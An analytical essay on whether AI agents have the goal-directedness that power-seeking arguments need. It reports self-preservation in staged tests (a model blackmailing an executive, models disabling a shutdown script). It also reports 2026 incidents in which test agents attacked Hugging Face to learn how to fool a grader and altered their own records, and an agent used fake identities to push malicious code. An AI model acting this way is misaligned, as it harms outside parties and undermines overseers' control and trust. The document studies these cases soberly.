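The skeptics' best argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter could swap the cheese for bread, but some further pair of descriptions would always fit the results equally well. This is a real difficulty, and it affects the power-seeking argument, which depends on how far ahead an agent's goals extend. An agent that wants to raise sales in June and one that wants to raise sales for as long as possible would act much the same on most days in June, but only the second has much reason to care whether it is still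 running in July. Still, a test that ran into July could distinguish these two goals, so the difficulty makes some questions about goals hard to answer without making them all meaningless.

Another objection is that the usual methods treat an agent as if it were alone. If two mice compete for the cheese in a maze, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Agents sold as products regularly deal with people and other agents, so this growth seriously limits what anyone can compute about them.

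Some of the other examples are weaker objections to MEG. One is a maze with no cheese, where a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. But MEG is zero for every mouse in that maze, which seems the right score when there is no evidence either way.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes, arguing that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a probe to identify from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. However, the tasks were simple exercises in sorting data points, and the probe used the raw parameters, whereas Arghal and colleagues probed a single model's activity as it worked. The result is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on every model.

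Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if the people who use them state their assumptions. They recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations, but admit that these simulations would become outdated as people found new uses for agents.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a related conclusion from reinforcement learning, that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. For example, a thermostat is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition only if we include its designers. This doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but a passenger on a train can still measure how fast it is approaching the station. Once testers have agreed on the outcomes, the situations and the boundary of the system, they can agree on a MEG score.

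Sceptics also doubt that agency is a *natural kind*, a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. Gold is a natural kind, unlike weeds, which are just plants that somebody doesn't want. "Agent" may be more like "weed", a convenient summary of many separate facts about how a system takes in information and acts on it. Sceptics worry that people who forget this will assume every agent is really trying to become a utility maximiser, and will see human beings, with their muddled and incomplete preferences, as failed attempts at one. A woman choosing between writing and law might know that she would rather do either job well than badly, but have no settled view about which career she prefers. She can still avoid exploitation by refusing any swap that isn't a clear improvement.

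One reply to the objection that agency is not a natural kind is that a natural kind only has to be useful in science, and agency meets that standard about as well as many concepts in biology. Another is that the objection applies to *rationality* rather than agency, since many accounts of agency never mention utility. Both replies seem right, but the sceptic's practical advice still holds that evidence that a system pursues some goals is not evidence that it is becoming a maximiser.

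*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) denies that agency is a property of individuals. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, it argues that agency emerges from social interactions, is inseparable from accountability, and can vary with the observer or the legal setting. It adds that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because blame can then fall on the model instead of the firm that built it. This is persuasive as an account of responsibility, but it has less bearing on goal-directed behavior, which can occur regardless of who is held accountable for the harm it causes.

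At a Montreal symposium in May, the philosopher Jeff Sebo sensibly proposed asking about the specific capacities that matter for the question at hand, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents (recorded in Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). For the power-seeking argument, those capacities are the seven required properties.

### Which required properties the measures reach

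| Measure | Preferences over outcomes | Large or long goals | Stable preferences | Search for means | Model of its situation | Weak constraints | Capability with opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adaptation to changed effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the tester picks such outcomes | No | No | No | No | No |
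| Use of capability (Everitt and colleagues) | For the assigned goal | No | Partly | Partly | No | Not so far | Capability only |
| Behaviour and probes (Arghal and colleagues) | For the assigned goal | No | Partly | Partly | Only its place in the maze | No | Capability only |

The measures of goal-directedness are best at assessing whether a system favours an outcome at all, which the scales of agenticness assessed poorly. A "yes" in that column still depends on the tester having thought of the right outcome.

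Stability is harder to measure. Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* distinguishes accounts of agency based on patterns in behaviour from accounts based on what a system represents internally. A pattern in behaviour already implies some coherence, because a system that kept undoing its own work would not show one. An internal representation of a goal implies much less, because the system might represent several goals and serve a different one each time, like a person who diets one day and overeats the next. The small model's tendency to go after useless keys is a mild case of this, and a probe that found only the goal square would have missed it.

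The experiments used blocks and mazes, so unsurprisingly none of them tested whether a system understood that people could switch it off. None tested restraint either, although Everitt and colleagues' score could be adapted to do so. They observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness; for example, making money is good, but not by fraud. Suppose the blocks task included an extra-tall block that the tester told the model not to touch. A model that left it alone would build a lower tower than it could have, and its score would go down if the tester counted the forbidden tower among those it was able to build.

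## What tests and incidents show about the goals of current AI agents

A block-stacking task gives an agent nobody to deceive and no threat of being switched off partway through. Other experiments have given models more reason to misbehave. In July 2026, agents in two cybersecurity tests also attacked real organisations without being asked to. Together, these results provide good evidence about some of the required properties, especially the search for unrequested means, but very little about others.

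### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for preferences in language models by asking them to choose between outcomes. It then tested whether each model's choices fitted a single utility function, which gives every outcome a score. A model that prefers a holiday to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a holiday fails this test, because no set of scores fits all three choices. More capable models' choices fitted better, and the paper concluded that these models are forming value systems that nobody programmed.

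The study measured answers to questions, so this apparent evidence of preferences over outcomes, the first required property, may have another explanation. A model trained on human writing could answer consistently by predicting what a thoughtful person would choose, just as it can consistently identify the larger of two cities without caring about either. More capable models would also be better at this, so the trend doesn't show which explanation is right. Forced choices also reveal little about how strong a preference is, because a model that slightly favours one outcome can look much like one that would go to great trouble to get it.

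A harder test would give the model tools and a job, and check whether it did the job worse to bring about outcomes it had ranked highly.

### Goals over a long run

An agent shows *goal drift* when it gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the first. Every agent drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and when something in its environment pushed it away from its goal. Some resisted drift much better than others. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest test.

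Arike and colleagues found signs that agents drift from their assigned goals partly because they match patterns in their transcripts, and that they do this more as the transcript grows. For example, an agent told to cut a firm's emissions might first have to make money to pay for the cuts. After fifty profitable trades, it may make another simply because its transcript is full of them. An agent that drifts like this would be bad at carrying out a long plan to gain power, but it might also keep accumulating money that served no goal. Instrumental convergence wouldn't explain that behaviour, though the result could be just as bad for the firm's owner.

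*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same software and argues that pressure from an agent's context, the text it is processing, can undermine its goal.

In a 2025 position paper, Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett doubt that an agent built on a language model has a stable identity, because the model has no memory between calls and its output is partly random and sensitive to small changes in wording. They are right about how the models work, but the power-seeking argument requires only a preference that lasts as long as the plan, and one agent could stop partway and another could finish it.

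### A wrong goal or a hot mess

When an agent fails, it may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

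Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. Suppose an office repeatedly asks two agents to order 100 chairs. One always orders 110, while the other orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The second agent's error is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, and it alone behaves as if it favoured extra chairs.

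Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Longer attempts at the same question were also much less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

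Model size had a mixed effect. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

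Hägele and colleagues predict from this that advanced AI will fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more often than it will consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their work is the best evidence against the third required property, stable preferences, but it has two weaknesses.

Error-incoherence measures how much results vary, which isn't quite the same as how much goals vary. A fox trying to reach a hen may damage the henhouse door one night and the wire the next. An observer who recorded only the damage would see inconsistency, even though the fox had the same goal both nights.

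Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the other weakness, which is that their tasks rewarded the right thing. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. One example of rewarding the wrong thing is a test that some agents can pass only by cheating.

### Staged tests of harmful means

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In an account that appears in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported at least some willingness to do such things in models from every major developer it tested. It attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning"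 and said it knew of no such case in real use.

Critics find the scenario contrived. Anthropic had written the affair into it and left the model few other ways to avoid shutdown, so a model trained on many thrillers might produce blackmail because that is what usually comes next in such a story. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it wrote that it was in a test (6.5%), which counts against this explanation. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote rather than assigned at random.

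Ambiguous instructions are another explanation. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had reported that some models working through a list of problems disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this test in 2025 and pointed out that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This explanation is convincing for that experiment, because a model trying to survive for its own sake, or for the sake of some hidden goal, should have kept resisting.

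Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a broader criticism that year, comparing research on AI "scheming" to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controlled comparisons. The warning still applies to the incidents of 2026, which produced hundreds of striking anecdotes. But the objection that the evidence is contrived doesn't apply to these incidents, because nobody wrote them as a story about a dangerous AI.

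### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into a given program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. According to the instructions given to agents, any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks may have had no workable solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents mentioned in their messages to one another.

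OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. When they report that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are mostly relying on that reasoning. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

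Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they didn't simply submit them. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. OpenAI says the attack didn't improve their scores.

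Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
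| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions than the investigators do, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test.

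Hugging Face's staff reached a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He thought it was fairly cautiously finding out what it could do.

This is strong evidence for the fourth required property, the search for means that nobody requested. Like the fox, the agents looked for another route when one was blocked. Ambiguous instructions can't fully explain this, because many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

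This incident also comes closer to instrumental convergence than the staged tests do. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Agents with different tasks gathered the same general-purpose means, much as Bostrom predicted. However, their goals were less varied than his argument supposes, because they were all trying to satisfy what they took to be the same grader.

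The main rival explanation is that the agents were following one another. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and an agent that came across the message board found requests and assignments there, which it may have taken for instructions. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but they were reading each other's messages, so they can't be counted as 533 independent trials. The agents that used the board at all made up no more than 6% of those OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

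### AISI's cybersecurity tests

AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks later. It was giving agents a challenge on a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

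In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task, and the deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. But nobody had told them to leave outside systems alone or not to deceive people. AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need these instructions.

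The ten runs aren't ten independent cases. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public notes and accounts it left. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of thing "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Genies in folklore often misunderstand the wish, or pretend to, but many of the agents at Hugging Face recorded what their instructions meant and went ahead anyway. GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's cancer question suggested that a model can understand what people want, and these agents show that a model can understand it and still not do it.

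### How far the agents' goals reached

The agents at Hugging Face had the second required property, large or long goals, to a modest degree. Some ran for days, which was long enough for credentials to be useful.

A few agents worked for results they wouldn't be around to use. The agent that set up the main message board later met a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent its notes to the new one, which expanded the work into several projects involving hundreds of agents. The aim outlasted the agent that had started with it, so Perrier and Bennett's doubts about identity offer limited reassurance.

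The agents' attitude to their own survival helps test Bostrom's argument that agents will usually try to keep running. Many of these agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs or ruin their chance of passing. Most seem to have believed that they had already ruined that chance by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. One, asked to sacrifice a very large remaining budget, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still had a good chance of passing, called off its own experiment after judging that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

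That pattern fits a system that treats its continued operation as a means to completing its tasks. If these agents had valued survival for its own sake, they should have tried to keep running even after their tasks became hopeless. But the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that agents did what other agents pressed them to do, and recruiters on the message board sometimes pressed hard.

All the aims that Wijk and colleagues describe related to the test. They found no agent trying to secure its future after the evaluation or to gain lasting control over people. But their independent investigation covered only events up to 13 July, and agents went on to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure by 19 July. The investigators also did not try to establish whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

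### What the agents understood about their situation

Agents kept track of their remaining budgets and recognised that submitting an answer would end their runs and that copies of the same model were working on related tasks. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in altering the record of their own actions to fool the grader, and about 7% made small alterations as experiments. The mouse-in-a-maze experiments could have detected far less than this.

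The agents put great effort into understanding a check that didn't exist, but they showed little concern that a grader might read their reasoning, which a grader with their full transcripts could have done. They also wrote very little about avoiding detection by people. When Hugging Face shut them out, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

This falls well short of Carlsmith's strategic awareness, which is about power over people. These agents had a detailed, partly mistaken idea of how they would be graded, but it included little about the people who could stop them. That may reflect what was relevant to the task more than what the models can represent, so an agent with more reason to think about its overseers might not ignore them.

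### What held the agents back

The agents did show some restraint. One could have emailed the owner of a private dataset but first asked the other agents for consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. According to OpenAI, a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

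Wijk and colleagues found, however, that ethical worries rarely changed what an agent did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that paused over concerns about unauthorised harm, then resumed when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Agents considered alerting a person in only three to six transcripts, and none of those agents did so. The agents at Hugging Face had declined to use deceptive emails, but the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test did something very similar.

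After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using the scaffold and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but if the result holds up, it is the nearest thing to the controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It also suggests that the strength of an agent's constraints depends on the surrounding software and instructions as well as the model.

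The two incidents are not isolated. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's report on METR's call for companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour. A collection of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody writes up the uneventful runs. AISI's figures do include those runs, and the agents showed no such behaviour in 112 of 122.

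### Capability and opportunity

On the seventh property, the attack on Hugging Face shows that current agents can break into a well-known technology company when they have enough time, numbers and freedom. The agents pooled their discoveries and so reached results that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They also wasted much effort, blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

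The people running the tests created much of the opportunity. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI also wasn't running its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In AISI's case, one sceptical volunteer was enough to stop the most serious attempt, but AISI thinks several others failed only narrowly.

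### The evidence for each required property

| Required property | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences over outcomes | Agents worked for days towards a passing grade (Wijk and colleagues) | Agents readily adopted goals from one another (OpenAI) | Whether the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found predict costly actions |
| Goals large or long enough for extra resources to matter | Agents collected credentials for general use and passed on unfinished work (Wijk and colleagues) | The aims that investigators identified all concerned the test | Whether any agent favours an outcome that lies beyond its task |
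| Preferences stable across contexts | One agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (Arike and colleagues) | Errors became less consistent as models reasoned and acted for longer (Hägele and colleagues) | Whether an unintended goal would persist for weeks in an agent with memory |
| Search for means that nobody requested | Agents attacked Hugging Face, and one invented identities to deceive a maintainer (AISI) | Many tasks had no known solution, and 112 of AISI's 122 runs had no such actions | How often agents do this in ordinary use |
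| A model of its own situation | Agents tracked their budgets, the grader and the end of their runs (Wijk and colleagues) | They were wrong about the grader, and one took a lockout for a technical fault | Whether agents would plan around people who could retrain them or switch them off |
| Weak competing constraints | Over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack (Wijk and colleagues) | Some refused, and ordinary product settings could cut the tendency more than 100-fold (OpenAI) | Whether restraint would hold if the possible gain were much larger |
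| Capability with opportunity | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems (OpenAI) | The testers had switched off filters, and a person stopped the worst attempt in AISI's test | What the same agents could do against full safeguards |

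## Whether markets and training favour the goal-directedness that risk arguments need

Many people who worry about AI expect product agents to become goal-directed agents as developers keep training and selling more capable ones. They argue that customers will pay for systems that pursue outcomes, that training will reward such systems, and that systems with inconsistent preferences will tend to make those preferences consistent. Even if all of this is true, the resulting systems could be much less goal-directed than the agent in the power-seeking argument.

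### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone should expect advanced AI to be an agent. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his criticism at length. His example of a safer kind of AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick her into taking the first.

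Karnofsky described tool AI and agent AI as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought programmers could usually separate the two steps, so even a very capable AI could run as a tool. He also addressed the worry that somebody racing for power would build an agent anyway. He answered that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents.

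Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that explaining *A* to the user is much harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which nobody could check. Biologists might be unable to verify that a recommended DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer. Programmers could reward the tool for explanations that users find understandable, but the tool would then choose its words for their effect on people and might learn to mislead them.

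Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software doesn't wait for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver approving each change, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

Karnofsky was right that choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out, but this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. A coding agent that shows the developer each edit and waits for approval is close to his tool. If she removes the approval step, the same model acts without her. That changes who carries out the action, but not whether the model favours an outcome. Karnofsky's "agent" combined acting on its own with favouring an outcome, and later arguments often did too.

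### Why agents might outcompete tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to win in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is that people are slow. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast computer could only double its speed. The overseer may eventually stop adding anything, too. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, people mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 their mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly cost them games.

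Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. It can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only report its answer. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and a buyer who worries about agents may doubt that it has.

The commercial argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. But Gwern's examples mostly show that customers want a task done. People would rather reach their destination than get good directions, but a car can take them there without having any goal for where they go tomorrow. In a discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter who worked in high-frequency trading noted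 that the industry's programs were among the most autonomous in use, yet were tightly limited in what they could do.

*Tools want to become agents* suggests another route. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources she controls, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. Somebody still has to accept the recommendation, though a user in a hurry might well accept it.

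### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests that the market might produce a great many AI services instead of one superintelligent agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up the question behind this as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" The services would translate, design, predict what people would approve of, and develop further services. Together they could do any task a general agent could. Some services would be agents, but people would not need an all-purpose agent to make progress.

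Drexler argues that optimising a system more strongly can make it safer. His example is a racing car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers because engineers left out whatever didn't make it faster. If an AI service has a task with limits in space, time and scope, and developers penalise it for using resources or causing side effects, its objective gives no value to distant consequences. A group of services also wouldn't necessarily behave like a single agent, because some could compete, others could criticise their proposals, and a client could consult each separately.

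Developers now sell language models that translate, write code and plan journeys, because broad training turned out to be a good way to produce all these abilities at once. Drexler had expected more specialisation. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because keeping unneeded abilities would take too many resources. His point about limited tasks has held up better, as a coding agent's job usually ends when the code works. But a general model brings to a limited job a lot of knowledge the job doesn't need, such as how evaluators detect cheating.

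Drexler warned that combinations of AI services could behave like dangerous agents without anyone intending it. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Grace's pseudo-agents

Even if markets favour agents, these may not be the kind that risk arguments describe. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people use "goal-directedness" both for whatever markets, training and consistency favour and for a zealous drive to control everything. Nobody has shown that these are the same thing. If they aren't, the argument shifts between two meanings of "goal-directed", much as the simpler argument does with "agent".

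Utility maximisation would make most goals dangerous. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would still compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it, because each could use all the energy there is.

A system can also tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems *pseudo-agents*. No real system can maximise perfectly, so every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, including every human.

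Grace illustrates the range of goal-directedness with thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a better one uses a cleverer algorithm, and an even better one also controls the windows. A system much further along the range upgrades the house, buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She suspects that there is more than one scale, because valuing outcomes consistently may be quite different from tending to change oneself to become more consistent.

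*Weak pseudo-agents* make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot built entirely from reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north" and "if in the kitchen with hands by legs, raise hands to waist". With enough of these rules, the robot could keep a house tidy, but it wouldn't form strange new plans in situations its designers hadn't foreseen, and nothing in it would push it to become more of an agent. It would therefore lack at least one of the properties that the risk arguments require, the search for means that nobody requested.

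Grace doubts that buyers want the most goal-directed systems. Goal-directedness is useful because it saves the user from working out a strategy. But if something close to a maximiser tends to cause disasters, it should also tend to cause smaller surprises that customers would dislike. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by a test that OpenAI was running.

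She also asks how strong these pressures are. A pressure towards maximisation might be too slow to matter for decades, and nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. The goals might also be short-term. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game raising money for better chess computers.

If Grace is right, an AI might run Walmart by behaving like someone who is trying to make it profitable. The AI would forecast sales and plan for competitors, but it would not invent a technology to control shoppers' brains, because that isn't part of the pattern it learned.

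The Walmart manager is a better model of today's products than the robot. A coding agent that works out how to fix an unfamiliar error is doing more than following a list of reflexes. But it can still be following a pattern of ordinary professional behaviour, which often involves solving problems and rarely involves trying to seize power.

#### Jenner and Treutlein's reply

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that Grace's objections either already have answers or don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. They define goal-directedness as the ability to achieve objectives reliably, and argue that it becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex. The usual instrumental means could be useful to a system pursuing a very complex objective, even if the system isn't a perfect maximiser.

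This argument is persuasive against the house-tidying robot as a model of advanced AI. Nobody could program enough reflexes to cure an unfamiliar disease, so a system that cured one would have to find new methods. The argument is less persuasive against the Walmart manager. Human managers reliably achieve complex objectives over many years, and very few try to take over the government to protect their profits, so we can't infer from reliability alone which means a system will refuse to use.

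### Coherence arguments

Perhaps the pressure towards goal-directedness comes from inside the system. A *coherence argument* starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap she prefers. A trader swaps her apple for a pear, the pear for an orange, and the orange for an apple, charging a penny each time. She has an apple again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can start over. Economists and philosophers call this a *money pump*.

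Under certain assumptions, an agent that avoids all losses of this kind behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people infer that a very capable AI will be a utility maximiser, because it would surely notice such losses and avoid them.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this doesn't follow, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect utility maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Yet this robot has no use for money or power.

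Shah thinks calling something goal-directed should help us predict what it will do in new situations. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses, one that searches through the possible moves and one that looks up its move in a large table. Both play perfectly, so nobody could distinguish them by watching ordinary games. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anybody, even though both programs were coherent all along.

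Shah's objection shows that coherence alone does not create a dangerous goal. Grace has argued separately that coherence arguments still exert some force on a system that already has goals. The woman with the fruit has a reason to change because she loses something she values by carrying on, while the twitching robot does not.

It is less clear where the change leads. Grace gives the example of a system that likes apples more than bananas, bananas exactly as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. It notices a problem with how it values oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. But it still likes bananas more than pears, so a trader can now take it from apple to pear to banana and back to apple, for the same profit as before. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

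A product agent's developer would make most of the repairs. A company has good reason to fix an assistant that books a flight, cancels it and books it again, but much less reason to make the assistant rank every possible future of the world.

### Soares on wanting

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues from what difficult work requires rather than from the theorems. Any long project in the real world runs into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched to something else at each one would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

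He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants, but people ended up wanting good food, warmth and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. An AI trained on long tasks might similarly end up with "a tangled web of correlates" of its training goal. If people then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle to get round, which it would by then be very good at doing.

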